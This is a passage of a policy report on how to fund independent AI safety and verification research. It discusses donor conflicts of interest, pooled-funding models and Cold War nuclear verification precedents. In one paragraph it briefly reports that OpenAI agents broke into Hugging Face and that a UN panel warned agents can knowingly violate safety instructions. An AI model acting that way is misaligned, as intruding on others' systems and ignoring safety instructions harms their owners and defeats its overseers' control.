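| Questions | Institute's own committees | Advisory board; lawyers for special projects | Themes agreed with BP, then the board | AI Security Institute and its advisers |
| Selection | Experts without a payer's approval | Advisory board; lawyers for special projects | Board, half of it appointed by BP | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
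| Access and data | Written agreement with the data's owners | Companies kept their own research secret | Public data archive | Developers control access to their models |
| Publication | No review by payers | Mostly free for ordinary grants | No approval from BP | Not covered in OpenAI's announcement |
| Future income | Two payers with opposing interests | One industry, year after year | Fixed sum over ten years | One round; no similar programme likely in 2026 |

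### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research instead of funding it, but it has faced similar questions about its independence. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's safeguards in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not publish the amounts, any conditions or its members' own interests.

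The Umeå group stresses that this is not evidence of capture. It is equally concerned about how the panel chose its subjects. The report gave more attention to the risks of frontier AI than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some prominent panel members. Without a published method, readers could not tell whether the panel had weighed the alternatives. The panel also warned that developers assess their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence about what those systems can do.

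The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces some of these gaps to the panel's creation, when governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, governments created a plenary of all member states to set rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, had defended its independence in July, describing it as "40 scientists from 37 countries, created by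 the UN to be independent" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Her description covers how the UN set up the panel but not its donors' investments.

At least one donor, the Omidyar Network, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The disclosure did not give the size of the holding. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if the panel criticised the company, or gain if it criticised a competitor.

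A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding. Days before the investigation appeared, the panel published a brief about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions", according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A panel under OpenAI's control would hardly have chosen that subject. But the brief doesn't show what the panel may have left out elsewhere, and the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published every interest before a journalist did.

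Members have ties of their own. Joelle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her expertise is useful to the panel, and her employer is public knowledge. Smaller interests, such as consulting fees or shares, are harder to see. Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling them. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open approach, together with rules on when members must withdraw from a decision.

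### Governments with companies to protect

Publicly funded research can still be biased towards the governments that pay for it. American installations hold 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and Chinese ones hold 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures in The National. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments that could contribute most to a fund therefore also have the most to lose if it publishes unfavourable findings about their companies.

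A government can influence research by cutting off access to AI models, even if it never refuses a grant. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. According to Rudaw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues.

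The government had a security reason for its order, and 18 days is a short time, but a researcher in London or Toronto would have had to stop a study of either model halfway through, whoever was paying. No rule about donors could have prevented that. A fund can only reduce the damage, for example by supporting teams in several countries and research on models that anyone can download.

Government funders also influence projects through routine oversight. The UK AI Security Institute expects researchers it funds to report against performance measures and attend regular progress meetings. These requirements protect public money and may improve the work, but they also give officials repeated chances to suggest a more convenient direction. A fund should therefore record any change to a project's plan and who requested it.

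### Rules for a fund and what they cost

A fund should publish its research agenda and every donor's comments on it, and let a committee that includes no donors make the final choice. The committee could avoid the tobacco council's main fault by listing the claims that matter most to the public and reserving part of the budget for testing them. Some donors will give less or nothing as a result. Some of the reserved money may also go to weak proposals, because an important question doesn't always attract a good team.

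All money a donor gives to the fund should go through the same selection process, with none set aside for special projects. Developers would remain free to pay for research elsewhere, but not under the fund's name. This rule makes the fund less useful in an emergency, when a company might be willing to pay immediately for work on a newly discovered danger. A small reserve under the committee's control could cover such cases.

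Reviewers should declare their employers, shares, consulting work and recent collaborators, and withdraw where these overlap with an application. In compute verification, this could leave very few reviewers. If the field has 50 specialists, of whom 15 apply for grants and another 15 work closely with them, only 20 remain. The fund would have to recruit reviewers from chip design, computer security and statistics, and pay them to learn the subject. It would also lose some good specialists who refuse to publish their finances.

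A separate committee should assess the finished research, as at HEI. This requires a second group of experts and delays the results. The fund could shorten the delay by letting researchers publish findings as soon as they are ready, clearly marked as unreviewed. Some would contain mistakes, and a wrong claim that a model is dangerous could unfairly harm its developer.

If a project needs a developer's models or records, the developer should sign an agreement before work begins that specifies what access it will give and for how long. The agreement should not let the developer withdraw because it dislikes the findings. HEI's data agreement is a good precedent, but Harvard and the cancer society had asked for the reanalysis, whereas an AI developer may refuse to sign. The fund would then have to study another company's model or a downloadable one, and the least cooperative developer would escape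 examination. The fund could at least publish a list of developers that refuse.

Donors and developers should see a paper before publication only to identify trade secrets, personal data or dangerous technical details. Thirty days would be a reasonable limit for this review, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes and a public record of each deletion. The arbitrator would need legal advice and sometimes a security clearance. A serious vulnerability may take months to repair, so the arbitrator should be able to extend the limit.

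No single donor should provide so much that the fund could not survive its departure. If c is the largest share that one donor may contribute:

largest permitted gift = money from all other donors × c / (1 − c)

The other backers of the Alignment Project gave about £21.4 million. If each donor were limited to 20 per cent of the total, OpenAI could have given £5.35 million, only slightly less than it did. A 10 per cent limit would have cut its gift to about £2.4 million, and the project would have lost £3.2 million, or roughly seven average grants. The stricter limit makes sense only if the fund expects other donors to make up the difference.

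Donors should pay several years' contributions in advance, so that they cannot withdraw them after an unwelcome result. Researchers also need grants long enough that they don't have to look for their next job at a developer while they examine its models. Some projects will become outdated before these long grants run out, so the fund could keep the right to stop a project on scientific grounds, provided that the committee, not a donor, makes the decision.

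Donors with shares in AI companies are harder to deal with. Banning their donations would exclude much of the new philanthropy that people expect from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. A fund could accept their money if they disclosed their holdings and had no role in choosing questions, projects or reviewers. Even then, some of the public would distrust the results, and the fund might have to give up a large donation to keep the confidence of a government or a rival company.

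## Pooling money from many governments and donors

A limit on any one donor's share works only if other donors pay the rest. International organisations pool money in four main ways. In a replenishment, donors pledge money for the next few years of a fund's work, but the fund has the cash only once they pay. Assessed contributions are shares that a treaty or membership rule assigns to each state, usually based on the size of its economy. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies. An endowment is money the fund invests so it can spend the returns.

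| Method | Who can stop paying | How predictable the income is | Who usually votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replenishment | Any donor, by pledging nothing or not honouring a pledge | Fair within a round, poor between rounds | Donors, often with recipients or independent members |
| Assessed contributions | A state that withdraws or defaults | Shares are known, but states renegotiate the total | Member states |
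| Levy | Legislators, by repealing it; companies, by leaving the taxed activity | Rises and falls with whatever the levy taxes | Governments |
| Endowment | Nobody, once donors have paid | Good, apart from investment losses | Trustees |

States are obliged to pay assessed contributions, but many pay late. For example, members of the UN's weather agency owed it 29.1 million Swiss francs at the end of 2024, equal to about 42 per cent of that year's assessment (WMO, 2025).

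An endowment gives researchers the most security but requires far more money at the start:

endowment needed = annual spending / share of the endowment that can be spent each year

An endowment paying out 4 per cent a year would need $2.75 billion to cover the verification programme costed earlier at $110 million a year. A fund that spent everything over ten years would need only about $890 million, if its investments earned 4 per cent above inflation. The ten-year fund suits AI better because nobody knows which checks will matter in 20 years.

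Levies are rarer internationally, but the oil pollution compensation funds have relied on one for decades. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member country in a year pay according to the amount they receive. The member governments, not the companies, vote on how the funds operate.

### Choosing research teams across borders

The closest model for pooling research money is the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP), which supports basic life science by international teams. Sixteen countries and the European Commission fund it. They approve three-year plans in a voluntary joint communiqué, most recently in July 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Key Role of Frontier Life Science Research Reaffirmed by International Commitment* (2026). Contributions are modest, with the United States committing $21.2 million for 2025 to 2027, or about $7 million a year, according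 to HigherGov's *Human Frontier Science Program 2025-2027*.

*Human Frontier Science Program* (2018), a brochure from Japan's medical research agency, AMED, describes three layers of control. A board of trustees sets overall policy, a council of scientists decides scientific matters, and separate committees review applications and choose the winners. Member governments control the budget and appoint the trustees and the council, but leave individual grants to scientists.

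This arrangement seems to select good research. Technopolis Group's *Organisational and process review of the Human Frontier Science Program* (2023) found that the committees largely succeed in identifying the most innovative ideas. Their procedures closely resemble those of national funders, and the review attributes the difference in results to a shared understanding of what the programme is for. It recommends that the programme grow gradually to preserve this culture. An AI fund could copy HFSP's rules in a month, but its reviewers would need several rounds of applications to develop similar judgment.

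For a later evaluation, the research firms Prognos and Digital Science analysed 15,945 HFSP-supported papers. HFSP announced in AlphaGalileo's *Independent International Evaluation Confirms Human Frontier Science Program Drives High-Risk, High-Impact Discovery* (2026) that more than a third were among the most cited 10 per cent in the world. About 17 per cent were cited in patents, although applicants do not have to promise practical use.

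High citation rates don't show how much the programme added, because excellent scientists would probably have published well-cited papers anyway. An earlier review, Science-Metrix's *Review of the Human Frontier Science Program*, made a fairer comparison by looking at papers on similar subjects, which it identified as those citing at least two HFSP papers. HFSP still did better than most other funders at bringing together outstanding interdisciplinary teams.

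Prognos' *Evaluation of the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP)* (2026) adds that many projects would have been much smaller, or would not have happened, without the programme. This is directly relevant to the question but harder to trust, because the evidence includes surveys and interviews with people the programme funded. HFSP also commissioned both evaluations.

### Paying for vaccines before an epidemic

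The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pools money from governments and philanthropies, as a safety and verification fund probably would. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum launched it in 2017 to develop vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to make. CEPI designed its board to have 12 voting members, four representing investors and eight independent. It also needs approval from a separate council of investors for its largest projects.

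COVID-19 was CEPI's main test. On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, CEPI announced support for three vaccine projects at Moderna, Inovio and the University of Queensland. It could act quickly because it already had money and staff, as well as contracts with two of the three developers.

The results were mixed, as expected from early bets. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March, and its vaccine became one of the most widely used, though the US government gave far more money than CEPI. Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December because it caused false positives in HIV tests. CEPI later committed up to $388 million to Novavax, whose vaccine worked but reached most countries about a year after its main competitors.

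CEPI, which jointly led the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, also takes credit for the delivery of nearly two billion doses, but it doesn't mention how late they came. COVAX had aimed to deliver about two billion by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that.

CEPI's first access policy gave it considerable influence over the price and supply of vaccines it paid for. Manufacturers objected, and in December 2018 CEPI adopted a shorter, more flexible policy that left most terms to individual contracts. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, protested that the new policy no longer guaranteed affordable vaccines, but strict terms might have left CEPI without partners. In 2021 Moderna sold most of its doses to wealthy countries, and CEPI, which had given the company only a small early grant, had little power to prevent this. An AI fund that pays 5 per cent of the cost of a company's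 new verification chip would have similarly little power to demand that every country can buy it.

CEPI has repeatedly raised less than it asked for. In 2022 it sought $3.5 billion for five years, and its pledging summit brought the total to about $1.5 billion. That total included $236 million left over from its COVID-19 work, according to Devex, a news outlet on international development, and several countries pledged money for less than the full five years. The pandemic was still under way, so the founders of an AI fund should not assume that a disaster would get it fully funded.

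CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031, of which it had $1.1 billion when it launched the plan. In May 2026 the European Commission promised up to €73.7 million, but only for 2026 and 2027, according to WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026). In September Norway pledged $106 million and Britain pledged up to $134 million (CEPI, 2026). Even if all this money came on top of the $1.1 billion, CEPI would still be more than $2 billion short.

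### Pledges and payments at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is much larger and gives recipients as much voting power as donors. Its board has 20 voting seats. Donor governments, foundations and companies hold ten, and developing countries, nonprofits and people affected by the diseases hold the other ten. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither group can approve spending without support from the other.

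An independent evaluation completed in 2009 found that the fund and its partners had raised large sums and helped to expand treatment and prevention. It also found serious weaknesses in the system meant to tie grants to results. In 2011 the fund cancelled an entire round of new grants because it expected too little money from donors.

The Global Fund's income has become less reliable in recent rounds. The fund reached its $14.02 billion target in 2019, but raised only $15.7 billion of the $18 billion it sought in 2022, according to Aidspan, which monitors the fund. Donor Tracker explains that money left over from the fund's COVID-19 programme covered most of that gap. The latest replenishment had reached $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026, about 70 per cent of another $18 billion target, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026).

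The Global Fund says political volatility, tight public finances and a sharp fall in aid have made it difficult to raise money. Foreign aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Even Britain, which co-hosted the funding round with South Africa, cut its pledge by £150 million, while South Africa doubled its own to $26 million (i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*).

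Donors can also fail to pay what they pledged. By March 2026 the fund had received $11.9 billion in cash from the 2022 round, or 86 per cent of adjusted pledges, leaving about $1.9 billion outstanding. At the same stage of the previous two rounds, it had received 92 and 95 per cent. If an AI fund hired researchers on the strength of pledges and 14 per cent of the money arrived late, it would have to delay projects or draw on its reserves. It could reduce this risk by committing only money that it has received or that donors have promised in a signed agreement.

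The fund also tried collecting pledges gradually, instead of at a single summit, so that donors with different budget calendars could join when they were ready. It concluded that this works only with a clear deadline, because donors otherwise put off deciding.

A large donor may also withdraw. The US government ended its support for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi then raised just over $9 billion for 2026 to 2030 against a target of $11.9 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*.

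### A fixed scale with a negotiated total

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries replace harmful chemicals. Wealthier members pay shares based on the UN's scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group.

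The scale sets each country's share, but the members still negotiate the total every three years. They first ask the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to estimate how much money developing countries need. A working group discussed the panel's figures in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026), and the members decided in November.

The panel's estimate for 2027 to 2029 was $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The members agreed on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. allAfrica reported after the meeting that only $360 million of that is new money and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years. The previous replenishment was a record $965 million (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)).

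A simple calculation shows why an assessed fund may still be short of money:

a country's payment = its share × total new contributions

A country with a 10 per cent share would pay $36 million towards the agreed $360 million. The same country would have paid $123 million if members had raised the panel's lower estimate entirely from new contributions. The fixed scale stops a country from shifting its bill to the others, but each country can still save money by arguing for a lower total.

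Unspent money strengthens that argument. Before the negotiations, the campaign group EIA (2025) complained that the fund was spending too little of its budget and missing opportunities to cut emissions. If an AI fund collected money faster than researchers could use it, donors would see the balance and cut their next contributions. Members could prevent this by building up the new fund's budget over several years.

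The Multilateral Fund has a good record despite these disputes. An outside evaluation in 2012 judged it broadly effective, and countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty's restrictions on trade in the chemicals also helped, as did the affordable substitutes that companies found. But developing countries accepted binding limits partly because others promised to help pay for compliance. States might similarly accept AI inspections more readily if a fund paid for the equipment.

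### Earmarking and national return

A contribution is earmarked when the donor specifies what it may pay for. The organisation's governing board sets the priorities for unearmarked money, as UN-Habitat (2025), the UN agency for cities, explains in its accounts. Even small research programmes receive both kinds. The *2025 Financial Report* of ECPGR, a European programme that conserves crop diversity, records about €1.06 million in regular contributions for the programme's current phase. Germany gave a further €173,420 in 2025 for two named projects.

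Whether earmarking changes anything depends on what the board would have done without it:

change in spending on a topic = earmarked sum − sum the board would have spent on it, or zero if that is negative

Suppose the board of a $100 million fund would choose to spend $30 million on research into checking chips. If a donor earmarks $20 million for that purpose, the board can shift its other money and still spend $30 million in total. If the donor earmarks $50 million, the board has to spend $20 million more on chips than it thinks wise, and better proposals on other subjects go unfunded. Small earmarks can therefore attract a cautious donor with little effect on what the fund supports, but large ones give the donor control over the research agenda.

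National return is the demand that a country's contribution be spent on its own researchers or companies. The European Space Agency applies this principle to industrial contracts. This helps persuade governments to contribute, but it can spread work across too many suppliers. Canada likewise funded Canadian researchers' projects in the Alignment Project.

Suppose two countries each put $10 million into a fund that awards 20 grants of $1 million. Reviewers rank the proposals, and 14 of the best 20 come from country A. Under strict national return, each country's researchers get back what their country put in, so each country gets ten grants and four strong teams in A lose to four weaker ones in B. If the fund instead guaranteed each country six grants and awarded the other eight on merit alone, all of the best 20 proposals would win. A guarantee does no harm if it is no larger than what each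 country's researchers would have won on merit. In compute verification, where some countries have no specialists at all, even a small guarantee could lead the fund to support weak work.

HFSP uses a milder incentive. Pincock's *Frontier of science expands* reports that when Australia and South Korea joined, their researchers gained the right to initiate projects but no fixed amount of money. Members can still benefit: Japan proposed the programme, and its scientists were prominent in the first round of awards, according to Dorozynski's *Japanese Researchers Take Spotlight In International Biomedical Program*. An AI fund could likewise let only researchers from member countries initiate projects, while letting people from any country join a team.

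### What a levy on frontier developers could tax

Several people have proposed that AI companies share their income, though mostly for purposes other than research. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from AI models, which governments would redistribute to the public. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which developers would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause would be voluntary, and it would raise nothing until a company made such profits, which would be too late for verification research.

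A levy for a safety and verification fund could be very small:

levy rate = annual budget / total amount taxed

On the middle estimate of AI research and development spending given earlier, $55.3 billion a year, a rate of 0.2 per cent would raise the whole $110 million for the verification programme. Collecting it fairly would be harder, and each possible base has a different weakness:

- Revenue is easy to check in company accounts, but a developer that used a powerful model only internally would pay nothing on it.
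- Research and development spending corresponds to the target in the Venice statement, but companies could label costs differently to reduce their bill.
- Training compute is more closely related to the risks of frontier models. However, it would give developers a new reason to understate their training runs, and tax officials would need the verification methods that the fund has yet to develop.
- Sales of AI chips involve only a few large suppliers, so governments could collect the levy easily. But hospitals and universities that buy the chips would also bear some of the cost.

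Revenue is probably the best initial base for a levy, because governments could use it immediately. A minimum threshold would exempt small companies. Each government would have to pass its own law, and a developer might threaten to move if only one country had a levy, though at 0.2 per cent the saving would hardly justify moving. Developers that pay the levy may also ask for seats on the board. Governments could refuse, as in the oil pollution funds, and still consult the companies about equipment.

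### Keeping a few large payers from controlling the fund

The safeguards against company influence also help against powerful governments, but a government has more ways to apply pressure. Under the Global Fund's voting rule, for instance, a country with one of the ten donor seats cannot approve or block a decision alone, however much it gives. It has influence mostly because it can threaten to stop paying. The United States provides a third of the fund's money and pledged $4.6 billion to the latest round, according to Devex.

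American law has long capped the US share of total contributions at 33 per cent. If such a cap applied to the latest round alone, the other donors' $8.05 billion would allow an American contribution of about $4 billion, which is $0.6 billion less than the United States pledged. The cap encourages others to give, because every extra $2 from them permits almost $1 more from the United States. But if the others cut their contributions by $1 billion, the permitted American contribution would fall by nearly $0.5 billion.

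A reserve deals more directly with a country's threat to leave. If one country paid a third of a $110 million annual budget, the fund would need about $73 million in reserve to replace that country's contributions for two years. That would give the board time to finish existing grants and look for other donors. Building the reserve would delay some research, but without it a single finance minister could close a third of the programme by withdrawing the country's money.

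A two-group voting rule like those of the Global Fund and the Multilateral Fund would protect smaller countries in another way. One group could contain the countries with frontier developers, and the other could contain the rest. Both groups would need to approve the budget and senior appointments, while scientists would choose the projects, as at HFSP. However, either group could block everything. The fund could prevent a complete standstill by continuing the previous year's budget until both groups agreed on a new one.

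### One global fund or several linked ones

A single fund would compare all proposals in one competition and could buy expensive hardware once instead of several times. It would also let countries with few experts contribute without setting up their own review process. However, its members would first have to agree on how to split contributions and votes, and on which country would host it. The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP) made its first awards in 1990, three years after Japan proposed it to other leading industrial nations at a summit, even though it involved friendly governments, an uncontroversial subject and modest sums.

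IDAIS wrote of "a series of" funds, and several linked national funds are more workable for now than a single fund. Governments could begin with existing agencies and budgets, and one country's departure would not stop the others. However, the funds might all back the same popular topics. To prevent this, they could share a list of research problems, use the same reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules, and put perhaps a third of their money into a common pot for international teams and shared equipment. Grants from the common pot would be awarded on merit alone, while each government could spend the rest of its money at home.

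Such a network could start without the United States or China. The former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe argued at a meeting on AI safety in New Delhi in February 2026 that middle powers could influence AI practices around the world through "pooled resources", among other means, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Middle powers can afford the sums involved. If ten of them each contributed $7 million a year, about what the United States pays towards HFSP, they would cover almost two-thirds of the $110 million verification programme.

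## Verification research that rivals can both trust

Middle powers could pay for verification research without the United States or China, but both countries would have to trust the resulting methods before basing an agreement on them. Chinese officials may suspect that an American-built device for recording a data centre's traffic also spies for Washington, while American officials may suspect that a Chinese-built one ignores certain traffic. Good test results would reassure neither government if its rival had both built and tested the device.

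Both suspicions came up in Geneva in 1958, when scientists from East and West discussed how to detect underground nuclear tests. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the scientists accepted only one way to tell a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while an earthquake first moves it down at some. Western experts objected that local staff could reverse the reading at most stations by switching a few wires, making a Soviet bomb look like an earthquake. The Soviet government feared that foreign inspectors would spy.

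Rivals can share the work in three ways:

- Joint development: engineers from both sides design and build the method together, and each side can reject any part it cannot inspect.
- Joint testing: both sides use the method on the same object at the same time, compare their readings and try to defeat it.
- Independent replication: each side builds its own version from a shared description and checks that the versions give the same answers.

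Joint development gives both sides the best knowledge of the equipment, but it is slow, and the engineers may learn how their rivals would cheat. Joint testing is quicker, but it finds only the faults that appear during the trial. Replication requires no foreign equipment, but both versions will share any mistake in the original description.

Rivals can also choose equipment at random. Suppose that one side supplies ten supposedly identical sensors, and the other picks one to use and takes the remaining nine apart. If the supplier has tampered with two or more, at least one of them will be among the nine. The supplier's best hope is to tamper with exactly one:

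chance that the cheat succeeds = 1 / number of identical devices supplied

With ten sensors, the chance is 10 per cent if taking a sensor apart always reveals tampering. The method suits cheap sensors much better than expensive racks of AI chips.

### Detecting explosions from far away

The United States would sign a test ban only if it included an effective control system, according to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the time of the negotiations. In September 1959 the Defense Department started Project Vela to develop such a system. Bates (1962), who worked in the Pentagon's test detection office, described the underground part of the project as the first full national effort to develop a specific arms control technology.

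Vela paid for satellites that could detect explosions in space, the first of which went into orbit in October 1963. It also paid for basic research on earthquakes, better instruments and a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which DARPA's *Vela* lists among the project's results. The network grew to about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Researchers anywhere could obtain copies of the recordings and check the American analysis for themselves.

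The Pentagon spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That is roughly $2 billion in today's money, or 100 times Milton's highest estimate of all spending on AI verification. The Pentagon's yearly budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and rose to $16 million by 1987. A later Air Force grant programme had such unstable funding that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

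The early spending produced results quickly. The experts of 1958 had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. About ten earthquakes a day produced waves of similar size. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of explosions of one kiloton or more would take some 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the global network the experts recommended.

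Project Vela was an American programme. Rivals first shared this kind of research on a large scale in the Group of Scientific Experts, which the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 at Sweden's suggestion. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and each government paid for its own stations and staff. Their job was to work out how countries could exchange earthquake data if a comprehensive test ban were ever agreed.

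The group ran three large trials. In 1984, about 75 stations in 37 countries sent in short summaries of their recordings, such as the time a wave arrived, over the network that weather services use. In 1991, participants exchanged full recordings as well, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed them. In the third trial, which began in 1995, a single international centre near Washington did the analysis. That centre had grown out of one that the Pentagon had funded for its own research, according to the National Research Council. The American facility became an international one only after other countries' scientists had spent years working with its methods and data.

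### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. American officials cited seismic measurements to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size.

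The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a recorder measures how fast the cable shortens, which indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements. The two sides agreed to try both in the Joint Verification Experiment.

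On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The host also measured each explosion, so both governments could compare several readings of it. Measuring cables placed so close to a bomb can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design, so the rules the two governments agreed in 1990 allowed the host to install devices to block those signals.

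In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used private money to put American seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan, under an arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The project could not settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, but it showed that the Soviet authorities would admit foreign scientists and their equipment. A philanthropic AI fund might be able to do something similar before governments are ready to.

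### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Unlike most seismic data, warhead designs have to stay secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without learning the plutonium's shape or exact mass.

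Their solution was an information barrier, a sealed unit that reads the radiation detectors and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The light turns green if the container holds more than an agreed amount of plutonium and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons. The host has to be sure that the unit reveals nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light is not wired to stay on.

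American scientists demonstrated a prototype to Russian and IAEA visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. The three parties ended the initiative in 2002 with the main technical problems largely solved and a model agreement drafted, but neither the United States nor Russia ever put weapons plutonium under this form of inspection. A green light meant that the container held weapons-grade plutonium, but it did not show that the plutonium had come from a real warhead, and more engineering would not have changed that.

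Britain and Norway tried joint development from 2007. Their work is unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them. British and Norwegian engineers designed a simple information barrier together. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the hosts from an imaginary nuclear state and Britons played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British site, and the two governments reported their findings to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

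The exercises showed that specialists without access to secrets could help design equipment that protects those secrets. But Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to cheat. Their engineers could disagree about a component without anyone suspecting espionage. An American and a Chinese team using the same procedure might need far longer to agree on a circuit board.

Britain addressed the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in mock inspections of its own sensitive sites from 1988 to 1990, which Milton recommends as a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with it through "managed access". During a surprise inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. No member asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

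### What the research caused

In most of the nuclear cases, politics mattered at least as much to reaching a treaty as verification methods did. Still, *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, the description of a talk for seismologists, credits the Vela research with providing the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

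| Research | When the method worked | When governments used it | What decided the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela (underground tests) | Late 1960s | Comprehensive ban signed in 1996 | Governments wanted to keep testing |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Third trial, from 1995 | Became the basis of the 1996 treaty's monitoring | End of the Cold War |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | Treaty in force in 1990 | Better relations, then agreed measurements |
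| Trilateral Initiative | Prototype in 2000 | Never | Neither government submitted material |
| UK-Norway exercises | Prototype by 2010 | Not yet in an arms control agreement | No treaty on dismantling warheads calls for it |

Partly because of doubts about seismology, the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests. If those doubts had been the only obstacle, governments could have banned underground tests a few years later. Instead, according to Richards and Zavales, six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over three decades, about one a week.

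They also criticise the way governments used the experts. Scientists could estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but governments had to decide how many misses they could accept. The British plan of 1958 would have left about 10 per cent of larger events unidentified. The Soviet Union estimated 20 such events a year and the United States 100, and the two sides disagreed about whether each should lead to an inspection, which no instrument could settle. An AI fund could avoid this confusion by asking governments, before the research starts, what size of hidden training run they need to find and how many false alarms they would accept.

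There is a better case that the Group of Scientific Experts made an agreement easier to reach. Negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994 and produced a text in under three years, partly because the delegates could adopt a monitoring system that scientists had already tried out. The group did not cause the political change that made negotiations possible. Without the group, governments would probably have needed several more years, and the opportunity might have passed. The treaty has still not entered into force because some countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

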